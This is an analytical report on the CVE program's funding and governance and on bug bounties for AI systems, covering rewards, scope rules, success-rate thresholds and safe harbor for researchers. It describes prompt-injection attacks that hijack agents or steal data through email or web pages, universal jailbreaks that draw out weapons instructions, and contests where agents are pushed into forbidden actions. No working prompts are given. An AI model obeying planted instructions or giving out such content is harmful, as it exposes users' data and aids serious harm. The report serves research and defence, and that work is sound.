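At the Black Hat security conference in August, CISA's Cerkovnik said that defining the program's importance in law would be "very helpful" but warned against specifying exactly how it should operate. She cited the example of a new pilot that lets selected AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they discover with their own models. Because of the pilot, the program may need leaders with AI expertise, and a law with narrow rules about board seats or new members could make it harder to add them. She did not say that this amendment would do so.

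Beardsley likes much of the proposal but fears that other countries might set up their own systems if CVE became an official function of the US government. He also notes that other countries cooperate happily with NASA and the US weather agency. The amendment asks CISA and NIST for a ten-year modernisation plan, and he doubts that the program can wait that long to deal with problems such as the flood of AI-discovered flaws.

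The amendment has not become law, and its prospects this year look poor. On June 30 the House voted 224 to 198 against the proposed terms for debating the defence bill, according to House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026). Beardsley understood those terms to include the CVE amendment. Government Executive reported that the House passed the bill in July but did not vote on the amendment, because the Rules Committee had not selected it. As of July, the Senate's version did not mention CVE either.

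The House and Senate must agree on a common text, and negotiators could still add a CVE provision. They had apparently not finished by October 6, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to both armed services committees (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). If the final bill leaves CVE out, the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress in January 2027. Their party will then control both houses, which may help.

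### The September 2026 quality framework

CISA can make some changes without Congress. On September 23, 2026, it published a white paper on what it calls CVE's "Quality Era", which follows a "Growth Era" when the program focused on adding numbering authorities and records. The paper covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records.

In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, Starks (2026) found experts who supported these aims but doubted the plan. Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype wanted to see better data before believing a new era had begun. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, considered the paper a basis for a future framework. She pointed out that CISA could already measure many of its proposed signs of success but had not published the figures.

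Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, complained that a large and growing share of new CVE records don't name the affected software in a machine-readable form. A company with thousands of programs can't easily match such a record to what it has installed, so even a prompt record is of limited use to it. Alrich thought nothing in the paper would fix this.

The paper's four areas do not include funding. A year earlier, CISA had said that many people wanted it to consider other funding sources. It promised to update them as it evaluated the options, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA weighs ‘alternative funding sources’ to preserve cyber vulnerability-tracking project* (2025).

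### Was the weak point the sponsor, the operator or the contract?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Ensuring the Longevity of the CVE Program* recommends understanding the program's problems before looking for solutions. This is good advice, because the proposed remedies address different weaknesses.

The immediate cause of the crisis was that the contract had an end date and CISA's internal review delayed its extension. The threat ended once CISA exercised the option to extend it. If Brumfield's report is accurate, the renegotiated contract deals with this problem.

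But a late signature would have mattered much less if someone else could have paid MITRE for a few weeks. Security companies depend on CVE and could afford to contribute. Sophos' *Moving CVEs past one-nation control*, for instance, explains that the company uses CVEs to write detection rules, prioritize patching and communicate with customers. In April 2025 such companies had no arrangement for paying, and there was no public sign of a reserve. If the $40 million award covered about a year, three months of operation would cost roughly $10 million. A reserve of that size would have given the board time to find another sponsor or wait for CISA.

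The funding problem was harder to work around because CVE had a single operator. Hundreds of numbering authorities could still describe flaws in their own products, but they relied on MITRE's service to add the records to the common catalog. But MITRE did not fail, and a second operator would also have needed money. A duplicate of the central service would protect CVE mainly against a technical failure or a dispute with MITRE, neither of which happened in 2025.

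Dependence on one sponsor was therefore the most serious weakness, and the new contract does not change that dependence. However, the case for this conclusion is not overwhelming. CVE has run without a lapse for more than 26 years, longer than CISA has existed. The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking claims after about 13 years even though it had several sponsors.

### Three remedies and their weaknesses

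CISA's preferred remedy is to keep leading the program itself, with secure federal funding. *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, a post on the agency's website by Andersen, a senior CISA official, argues that CISA should lead the program in the future. CISA describes CVE data as a public good that must remain free, and it wants stewardship without conflicts of interest. SecurityWeek reported that the agency also opposes privatizing the program.

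The argument about conflicts is strong. Many CVE records describe embarrassing mistakes by large software companies, and a program that relied on those companies for money might hesitate to overrule them. A government sponsor has less reason to protect them. But it may have political reasons to cut the program's funding, and a protected budget line can't prevent Congress from doing so. Because of the cuts at CISA, some experts have asked whether another organisation should take over the program.

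In *Thanks, but no thanks, CISA*, Tom Alrich objected to an earlier version of CISA's plans, pointing out that the agency doesn't run the program it proposed to improve. Because the plan did not mention MITRE, Security Boulevard asked in *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025) whether CISA intended to replace MITRE, which still runs the program.

The board members behind the CVE Foundation want an independent nonprofit to run the program instead. With enough contributors, it could survive the departure of any one government or company, and foreign users might see it as more neutral. But when the foundation launched, it had not announced a source of money to replace a $40 million contract. It would also need control of the catalog, or at least the numbering authorities' agreement to move. Without either, two organisations would be claiming to run the same system.

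How the foundation raised its money would affect what people reported. A KrebsOnSecurity reader suggested charging software companies for each CVE in their products, so that companies with fewer flaws would pay less. But many of these companies assign CVE numbers to their own flaws, and a charge for each would encourage them to fix some without publishing a record. A membership fee based on a company's size would avoid this problem.

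Companies and foreign governments could pay into a reserve alongside CISA's money without waiting for a foundation to be created. This would leave CISA in charge, remove the danger of a sudden stop, and cause much less upheaval than moving the whole program. The failed amendment would have allowed foreign contributions, so the idea already has some political support.

The European Union has begun to share the work of running CVE. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became a numbering authority in 2024 and a Root in November 2025. It now wants to become a top-level Root, with the same standing as CISA and MITRE. About a fifth of the numbering authorities are already European. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who leads ENISA's work on vulnerabilities, envisions organisations in Europe, Japan and perhaps elsewhere overseeing the authorities near them. Cerkovnik supports this and calls CVE a global program.

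ENISA also runs the European Vulnerability Database, which relies on CVE identifiers. If CVE stopped, both this database and the American one would lose much of their supply of new identifiers. Sharing oversight makes CVE less American, but the program still depends just as much on the central service that CISA pays for.

A fully decentralised system would remove that dependence. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, launched the Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE), which is one such system, in April 2025. Each participating organisation receives its own number and can then issue identifiers without asking a central body, so if one runs out of money, the others can continue. GCVE reserves the number zero for existing CVE records, so people can use the two systems side by side.

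This independence means that two organisations may give the same flaw different identifiers, with no central authority to resolve the conflict. Someone then has to work out which records match. CVE was created in 1999 to end that kind of confusion, and Beardsley says the program has only recently got it mostly under control. GCVE seems more useful as an emergency backup than as a replacement for a working CVE.

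### Which AI flaws can get a CVE identifier?

CVE's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. The definition doesn't exclude AI products, but it covers only some of the ways they can cause harm.

| AI flaw | Can it get a CVE identifier? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary security bug in AI software | Yes |
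| Prompt injection that exposes data or triggers unauthorised actions in a particular product | Yes, if a numbering authority accepts it as a vulnerability |
| Jailbreak that only gets a model to write forbidden text | Usually not |
| Biased, false or otherwise harmful answers to normal requests | No |

An example of the second kind is CVE-2025-32711, which Microsoft published in June 2025 for a flaw in its Copilot assistant. An attacker could have used a prompt injection in an email to steal a company's private data. Although the attack exploited a language model, the flaw fitted CVE's definition because it affected a named product and threatened confidentiality.

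Jailbreaks are harder to fit into the CVE program. A jailbroken model's answer could help someone cause serious harm outside the developer's systems, even if those systems are secure and the model reveals nothing private. OpenAI draws much the same line in its public bounty, which also excludes jailbreaks. Researchers who find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that reliably gets a model to break its rules across many requests, may therefore have no open program that will pay them and no public identifier to show for their work.

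The new pilot for AI companies does not change this. It concerns vulnerabilities that companies find using AI, mostly in other people's software, rather than flaws in how AI models behave. When Cerkovnik said in April 2026 that AI companies "should be better represented" in CVE, she was responding to the growing number of software flaws that their models can find.

No public register covers jailbreaks and harmful model behaviour the way CVE covers software vulnerabilities. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused, but it doesn't give each underlying flaw an identifier. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, does catalogue flaws, but it has no equivalent of CVE's network of more than 530 numbering authorities, in which suppliers regularly publish records about their own products.

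The lack of a common catalog of jailbreaks makes triage harder. When a researcher reports one, the developer can check whether it has seen the technique before, but can't look up reports made to its competitors. A public register could fill that gap, but publishing every detail would help attackers. The register might have to list only an identifier, the affected models and the date of a fix, while developers shared the rest privately.

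Such a register would also face Alrich's problem of naming the affected product, because a developer can change a model without telling users. If a record named only the model, readers would soon be unsure whether it still had the flaw.

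## How long have bounties on AI systems lasted, and what have they paid?

None of the AI bounties still open today began before 2023, whereas the CVE program has run for more than 26 years. Most AI bounties have survived so far, usually by paying only for flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs. Bounties for jailbreaks mostly began as short campaigns for invited researchers, and two developers have since made theirs ongoing. Developers advertise top rewards of $7,500 to $50,000, but the few payout figures they have published suggest that an ordinary valid report earns far less.

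### Twitter's bias contest in 2021

In 2021, Twitter held what it called "the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty competition" (Twitter, 2021). The company had already described its own search for bias in its image-cropping algorithm and shared the code, and it asked outsiders to look for harms that its staff had missed. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter between July 30 and August 6, and four judges scored the entries.

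Twitter announced the winners of its AI bias bounty two days after the deadline. They shared $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

Twitter described the contest as a one-off. It told participants not to send bias findings to its regular security bounty, where staff would close them as "Not Applicable". Anyone who found a new harm on August 7 therefore could not earn a reward from Twitter.

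The contest format suited this kind of flaw. The judges could compare entries, so Twitter did not have to decide in advance what every possible harm was worth.

### Bounties for security flaws in AI products

OpenAI (2023) announced its first bounty on April 11, 2023, offering from $200 for a minor security flaw to $20,000 for an exceptional one. Bugcrowd managed the reports and payments, and anyone could take part. OpenAI paid about $18,000 for 14 flaws on the first day. About three-quarters of submissions got a decision within three hours, according to SC Media.

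The rules excluded jailbreaks and anything else about the content of the model's answers. The bounty was still running in July 2026.

Google and Microsoft followed in October 2023. Google (2023) added AI flaws to its existing reward program after making voluntary commitments on AI at the White House that July. The program covered attacks such as a hidden prompt injection that changed a victim's account or the theft of a confidential model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), but not false answers or jailbreaks that affected only the user's own session.

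In October 2025, Google moved these rewards into a separate AI program. According to SecurityWeek, the top reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app. Bonuses can raise this to $30,000. Press reports sometimes confuse the two figures. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives the base reward as $30,000 in one place and $20,000 in another.

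By December 2024, Microsoft was offering $4,000 to $30,000 for flaws in Copilot, its AI assistant, depending on the severity of the flaw and the quality of the report. A critical flaw earned $30,000 with a high-quality report but only $12,000 with a poor one. Moderate flaws earned nothing until February 2025, when the company began paying up to $5,000 for them, as Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025) explains. The $30,000 maximum still applied in 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*.

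Microsoft also offered up to $30,000 for flaws in the business version of Copilot between February 17 and March 18, 2026. Only researchers taking part in its live hacking event could claim these rewards.

Meta has paid for flaws in its generative AI products since 2023, according to SecurityWeek. The rewards are part of its general bounty and cover only privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data. xAI, the developer of Grok, has a bounty on HackerOne for product security but directs reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections to an email address instead.

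On May 7, 2026, Anthropic closed its disclosure program for security flaws to new reports and directed researchers to its bug bounty on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026). It promised to keep triaging the reports it already had. The bounty's rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers, which researchers can report to Anthropic by email.

### Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks

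Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks on August 8, 2024. It already ran an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was therefore slightly wrong to report that day that no technology company had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

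The new bounty instead tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as cybersecurity or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Researchers had until August 16 to apply for an invitation to the program, which HackerOne hosted.

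In early 2025 Anthropic also held a public contest with eight levels, which drew 339 participants. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another did so with a borderline-universal one, and the other two needed several jailbreaks.

Anthropic opened another invitation-only program in May 2025 and raised the maximum reward to $25,000. Participants tested an unreleased version of its classifiers, filters that check conversations for forbidden content. This time the company wanted only jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

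The program ended on May 18. Four days later, Anthropic announced a successor in an update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The new program would test the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's new model, and perhaps other safety systems later. Existing participants moved to the new program, and Anthropic kept taking applications.

In July 2025, only Anthropic, of the seven developers compared by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. The other six were DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI.

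The reward has since risen to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. If that figure is right, the maximum more than doubled in under two years. One possible reason is that stronger safeguards take researchers longer to defeat, so a fixed reward would pay them less per hour.

Anthropic also accepts reports from people who find universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or public forums. It promised to reply to successful submissions within seven days, but the essay found no explicit offer of money.

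### OpenAI's biology bounties and Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's first biology bounty opened for applications on July 17, 2025, and covered only ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten of its test questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several different jailbreaks. OpenAI would therefore pay at most $35,000 in main prizes, plus any smaller awards it chose to give for partial successes.

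OpenAI chose participants from a list of trusted specialists and from new applicants. They all had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company.

OpenAI later ran similar campaigns for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 campaign accepted applications from April 23 to June 22, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the top reward was still $25,000, but the number of questions had fallen to five.

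On July 9, while researchers were still testing GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into a continuing private program. It doubled the reward to $50,000, including for GPT-5.5. It kept GPT-5.5 in scope until July 27, as promised, and researchers who had already applied didn't need to reapply.

The program now has no closing date, but the model it covers still changes. After July 27, only GPT-5.6 was in scope, so a researcher who had spent weeks on a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 would have earned nothing by reporting it on July 28 unless it also worked on GPT-5.6.

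OpenAI has not announced whether anyone won an earlier prize, and the non-disclosure agreement prevents participants from freely telling outsiders. OpenAI might have doubled the reward because nobody had succeeded, because it wanted more people to try, or because it considered the work worth more.

OpenAI launched its public Safety Bug Bounty, hosted by Bugcrowd, on March 25, 2026. The program covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around the company's account controls, but not jailbreaks. It pays up to $7,500 for a serious flaw that researchers can reproduce consistently and report with clear steps for reducing the harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

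By the time of the Effective Altruism Forum essay, this bounty had rewarded six flaws. The average reward over the previous three months was $250, the lowest amount the program pays. The essay gives July 2025 as the program's start date, and six rewards would be very few for most of a year. But OpenAI gives a launch date eight months later. If the essay's date is wrong, the bounty was only a few months old, and the count is much weaker evidence of how well it was working.

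### Mozilla pays for flaws in other companies' models

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, launched the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) in 2024. In *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, it promised a bounty that would cover weaknesses in AI models themselves, not only in the applications built on them.

Mozilla sponsors 0DIN and its staff judge the reports, but most of the models the program covers belong to other companies. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists 41 models and products from 14 developers, including 12 from OpenAI and nine from Anthropic. Anyone old enough to sign up can report a flaw, except for groups such as people in countries under US sanctions and employees of the company whose product has the flaw.

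Unlike the developers' public bounties, 0DIN pays for jailbreaks. It usually pays $500 to $1,000, a small fraction of what OpenAI offers invited researchers for a universal jailbreak. Its top reward, $15,000, is for extracting a model's weights. 0DIN also lists a $100 reward for getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, but marks this category as not applicable for every model on its price list.

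Mozilla's 0DIN commits to paying researchers within 30 days of reaching an agreement with them, according to its terms updated on October 2 (0DIN, 2026). It then tries to contact the developer, which can ask for the full report. Mozilla can therefore pay for a flaw even if the developer never fixes it.

Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, but 0DIN often pays for duplicates too. For a low-severity flaw, the second reporter receives half the reward and the third a fifth. If the full reward were $500, 0DIN would pay the three reporters $850 in total. For a more serious flaw, the first reporter shares one reward with anyone else who reports it within seven days.

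### Huntr ends its open-source program

Huntr was the main example of an AI bounty closing. Adam Nygate's company, 418Sec, founded it in 2020 as a bounty platform for open-source software in general. By 2022 it was the fifth-largest CVE Numbering Authority, with a network of more than 10,000 researchers.

Protect AI, a security company in Seattle, bought the platform in August 2023 and limited it to AI and machine-learning software. Much of that software is open source, and Protect AI argued that few security researchers had the skills to examine it. Its first contest offered $50,000 and focused on Transformers, a widely used code library from the AI company Hugging Face.

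Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, acquired Huntr in July 2025. Less than a year later, Huntr announced it would end its open-source vulnerability program and run contests instead. Four other open-source bounties (curl, the Internet Bug Bounty, Node.js and Google) also stopped paying for some or all reports in 2026.

In *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, Huntr blamed the usual process of judging reports, citing slow triage, duplicates, long write-ups and arguments over severity scores. In its FAQ, Huntr said a major reason was to relieve open-source maintainers of triage. Neither document mentioned a shortage of money or a flood of AI-written reports.

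The new owner's business may also have influenced the decision. Huntr said it would help strengthen the defences in Prisma AIRS, a Palo Alto Networks product for securing AI. Contests seem more useful for that than reports about other people's code libraries.

In the new format, Huntr builds an AI agent, such as a mock stockbroking assistant, and gives it tools and restrictions. Researchers try to make it take forbidden actions. Because Huntr controls the agent, its system can detect a successful attack automatically. Cash prizes depend on each researcher's final place on a leaderboard.

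This removes most of the triage work that made the old program difficult to run. But the contests test agents that nobody uses for real work. Palo Alto Networks may learn something useful from an attack about defending similar systems, but the attack doesn't lead to a fix in the open-source software that companies already run.

Huntr scheduled the first contest for June 12, 2026, and the closure in stages:

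| Date in 2026 | Change to the open-source program |
|---|---|
| June 30 | Huntr stops accepting new reports |
| July 31 | Huntr stops processing the reports in its queue |
| August 30 | Researchers and maintainers lose assured access to old reports |

Huntr announced the closure before the first contest, so researchers had at least 18 days to submit new reports. Neither curl nor the Internet Bug Bounty gave that much formal notice. Huntr treated pending reports much more harshly, promising only to do its best to triage as many as possible by July 31. Any report it had not fully processed by then would stay private and earn nothing, even if the flaw was real and the researcher had reported it on time.

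By contrast, Google and HackerOne committed to working through their queues after pausing their open-source bounties. Huntr did not say how many reports it had waiting, so outsiders can't estimate how much its researchers stood to lose. It suggested that maintainers receive future reports through GitHub, but that wouldn't replace the rewards.

Huntr has kept one part of the old platform, which still pays for flaws in the file formats that people use to store and share AI models. It plans to eventually turn this part into a contest too, but has promised ample notice and says it will process all pending reports first.

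### What researchers earned

Programs pay their maximum reward only for the most serious flaws they cover, so the average reward is normally much lower. Even so, the gap at OpenAI was wide. The average was about 6% of the maximum on the first day of its 2023 bounty, and the recent $250 average in its Safety Bug Bounty was about 3% of that program's maximum.

Google has published the most detail about AI rewards. Its figures come from Google (2025) and from its Google review of the following year:

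| Google program or event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of AI rewards | over 150 | over $55,000 | about $370 |
| Live event on language-model products | 35 | over $87,000 | about $2,500 |
| AI live event in Tokyo, April 2025 | over 70 | over $400,000 | about $5,700 |

These averages include reports that earned nothing, so they understate what a successful researcher received. The Tokyo event paid about 15 times as much per report as the standing program had in its first year. Google invited the participants, who were probably more experienced than the public and less likely to send invalid reports.

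In the standing program, about one report in six led to what Google called key improvements. That comes to roughly 25 improvements for $55,000, or $2,200 each, before the cost of triage and fixes.

Google's totals are hard to reconcile. In October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn put all its AI-related rewards so far at over $430,000, but the three rows above already add up to more than $540,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports over $890,000 for the AI program in 2025 alone. Google may have counted some event rewards under other programs or paid them later. Its Android bounty also rewarded flaws in Gemini, so even the $890,000 figure may leave out some AI rewards.

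On that figure, AI accounted for about 5% of Google's bounty spending in 2025, but the AI program paid more than twice as much as the open-source program, which Google largely paused the following year.

Microsoft and Meta publish much larger totals, but these totals cover all their products. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That averages about $7,900 per rewarded report, but much of the money went to flaws unrelated to AI. Meta (2025) reported paying over $4 million for 2025. In *Meta paid a $10,000 bounty for a major AI privacy flaw*, Çıtak (2025) reported that the researcher Sandeep Hodkasia received $10,000 for a flaw in the Meta AI chatbot.

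The winning teams in Anthropic's contest received an average of $13,750 each. Split among all 339 participants, the same money would have been about $162 per person. Most people who try for a large jailbreak prize will probably earn nothing.

### How many programs have lasted?

The table covers twelve programs and counts each live event as part of the program that held it. It omits xAI's bounty because the start date is unclear.

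| Sponsor and host | What it covers | Who can take part | Began | Rewards offered and known payouts | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, on HackerOne | Bias in image cropping | Anyone | July 2021 | $7,000 paid in total | One-off |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Security flaws | Anyone | April 2023 | Up to $20,000 at launch; first-day average $1,287.50 | Continuous |
| Protect AI, then Palo Alto Networks, on Huntr | Open-source AI software | Anyone | August 2023 | $50,000 offered in first contest | Closed |
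| Microsoft | Security flaws in Copilot | Anyone | October 2023 | Up to $30,000 | Continuous |
| Google | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Anyone | October 2023 | Up to $30,000 with bonuses; over $890,000 paid in 2025 | Continuous |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws in generative AI | Anyone | 2023 | $10,000 paid in one known case | Continuous |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Flaws in many developers' models | Anyone | 2024 | Up to $15,000 | Continuous |
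| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Universal jailbreaks | Invited researchers | August 2024 | Up to $15,000, then $25,000, then a reported $35,000 | Renewed, now continuing |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Jailbreak contest | Anyone | Early 2025 | $55,000 paid to four teams | One-off |
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Accepted applicants | July 2025 | Up to $25,000, then $50,000 | Renewed, now continuing |
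| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Safety and abuse flaws | Anyone | March 2026 | Up to $7,500; recent average $250 | Continuous |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Security flaws | Anyone | By May 2026 | $100 for some minor findings | Continuous |

Two of the twelve were one-off contests. Two began as short campaigns that their sponsors renewed and later made continuous. Seven have stayed open since they began, and one has closed.

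These numbers probably make AI bounties look more stable than they are. A company can end a private campaign without announcing it, so failures are easier to miss than launches. The seven continuous programs have also had little time to fail, since two began only in 2026 and even the oldest are less than four years old.

Huntr and 0DIN are the only programs in the table whose sponsors paid mainly for flaws in other organisations' software. Palo Alto Networks has closed Huntr's open-source program, while 0DIN is still open, and two cases are too few to support a general rule. But these sponsors have less reason to continue than a developer testing its own product. When OpenAI closes a bounty, it loses reports about systems it has to protect, whereas open-source maintainers lost the reports when Huntr's program closed.

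## What makes outside researchers trust a bounty on AI systems?

A bounty can stay open for years and still put off good researchers. Before they start, they can judge a program only by its rules and by what they hear about how it treated others. The company whose product they criticise usually writes those rules, judges the reports and decides what anyone may publish.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), the broadest comparison of program rules, covers 264 companies that build AI products. It found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Most complaints about the rules come from people who test models themselves. They know the programs well, but they would also benefit from easier access and higher rewards.

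### Scope

AI developers generally accept reports of attacks on other people's accounts and data but reject reports of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found that all nine policies that took a position on unauthorised data access accepted reports of it, as did 10 of the 14 that took a position on prompt injection. Only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted false answers.

Researchers run into trouble when they find a serious problem that no program will accept. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe one such case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI) and reported it to the email address the company gives for such problems. The report included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

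The two also tried the feedback tools that Google recommends for harmful content. They received no acknowledgement after using the thumbs-down button, and neither the button nor the legal complaint form had a place to describe a method rather than a single bad answer.

Piao and colleagues quote Google as excluding jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because fully preventing it may be infeasible. The session argument works for rude language but not for weapons instructions, whose potential victims are outside the session. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that fixes take long-term work, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

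A narrow scope doesn't have to damage trust if it is clear, since researchers can take out-of-scope work elsewhere. Vague rules are worse than narrow ones. For example, OpenAI decides case by case whether to reward flaws outside its listed categories. This lets it pay for surprising discoveries, but researchers can't predict whether it will.

### How often must an attack work?

To qualify for OpenAI's bounty, a prompt injection must hijack a victim's AI agent at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this "far too high of a burden", because a flaw that works only once can still do a lot of damage.

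The arithmetic supports that complaint. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A flaw that works 5% of the time therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of working at least once in 20 attempts. An attacker who can retry freely has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14.

With prompt injection, the attacker may not need to retry. If 1,000 people's agents read a web page containing the planted text, an attack that works 5% of the time would hijack about 50 of them. The attempts may not be fully independent, and a developer that notices the attack can block it, so these figures are closer to an upper limit. But a flaw with a success rate far below OpenAI's threshold could still be serious.

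Reviewers have the opposite problem. An attacker needs one success, but a reviewer who sees only failures has to decide when to stop testing.

| Chance that one attempt works | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | Attempts a reviewer needs for a 95% chance of seeing a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

Suppose each test takes five minutes. A reviewer checking for a flaw that works half the time can reject the report after 25 minutes of failed tests, but checking for one that works 5% of the time takes almost five hours. Most reports to a typical program are invalid. A program with 570 invalid reports a year, as in the invented example used earlier, would need about 240 hours to check them all for flaws that work half the time, and about 2,800 hours for flaws that work 5% of the time.

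A threshold also helps separate attacks from ordinary mistakes. If an agent takes a wrong action 1% of the time with no attacker involved, it has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs, so one success in 20 is weak evidence that the planted text caused the problem. Checking a fix is difficult for a similar reason. If the attack worked 5% of the time before the fix, it would still have a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row even if the fix did nothing.

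These are good reasons to have a threshold, but they don't show that it should be 50%. A program could instead ask the researcher to do more of the testing. For example, the researcher might submit a log of 200 runs with the planted text and 200 without it, and reviewers could repeat a sample. The program could then accept a lower success rate for an attack that would cause greater harm.

OpenAI's rules already allow something like this. According to the passage quoted in the critique, the company will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher shows it was not a fluke. The critique also applies the 50% rule too broadly, since OpenAI's announcement limited it to prompt injection and data theft by outsiders. The critique's example of a terrorist group that needs only one successful jailbreak is reasonable for jailbreak programs, but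 this bounty excludes jailbreaks.

Other developers use less precise tests. Axios reported that in 2024 Anthropic wanted only repeatable jailbreaks that could consistently produce a variety of bad outputs. For its security bounty, Anthropic pays nothing if a report isn't detailed enough to reproduce the problem. OpenAI's number may be too high, but researchers can check their results against it before they submit.

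### Who may take part?

Anyone can report a security flaw to the large developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic choose who may compete for their jailbreak rewards. They ask for relevant experience, which makes it hard for newcomers to gain that experience. The June critique suggests a trial environment with no sensitive information, where people without a track record could show what they can do.

Personal connections may matter too. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's programs. Some applicants to developers' access programs never heard back. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out people who never started such research,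 including any deterred by the legal risk.

Developers have good reasons to select participants. Some programs offer access to unreleased safeguards, and a successful participant may obtain dangerous information. Selection also limits how many reports staff have to check.

Longpre and colleagues proposed letting universities, nonprofits or a public research body select which researchers get access. Each institution would issue its own access keys and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta has similarly given researchers access to social media data through the University of Michigan. But Longpre and colleagues recognised that a developer could still choose only a few friendly partners.

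### Safe harbor

Researchers outside these programs often have to break a developer's usage policy to test whether its safeguards work. The developer may then close their accounts or, in theory, sue them. By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. The company gave no refunds, so such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

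The 2024 paper asked developers to make two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbor.** The developer would not sue good-faith researchers under US anti-hacking or copyright law. It would treat their work as authorised and waive any terms of service that forbid it.
- **A technical safe harbor.** The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also offer a transparent appeals process and restore accounts that it had suspended by mistake.

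In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The paper argues that attackers would gain nothing by posing as researchers to claim legal protection, because the protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. This argument is less convincing for account suspensions, because a developer has to decide whether to suspend someone while the suspicious activity is still going on. The appeals process is therefore the more important part of the technical safe harbor.

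A safe harbor also reassures researchers less if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. Until May 2026, Anthropic's disclosure policy protected researchers who made a good-faith effort "in our sole determination". The policy excluded adversarial testing of Anthropic's models but invited people to report jailbreaks by email. Someone who reported a jailbreak could not be sure that the safe harbor covered the testing behind the report.

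HackerOne listed the same program as covered by its own standard safe harbor. HackerOne explains that, under those terms, a company and a researcher who disagree about good faith should both look to common best practices in security research. The researcher therefore had two different answers about who decides what counts as good faith.

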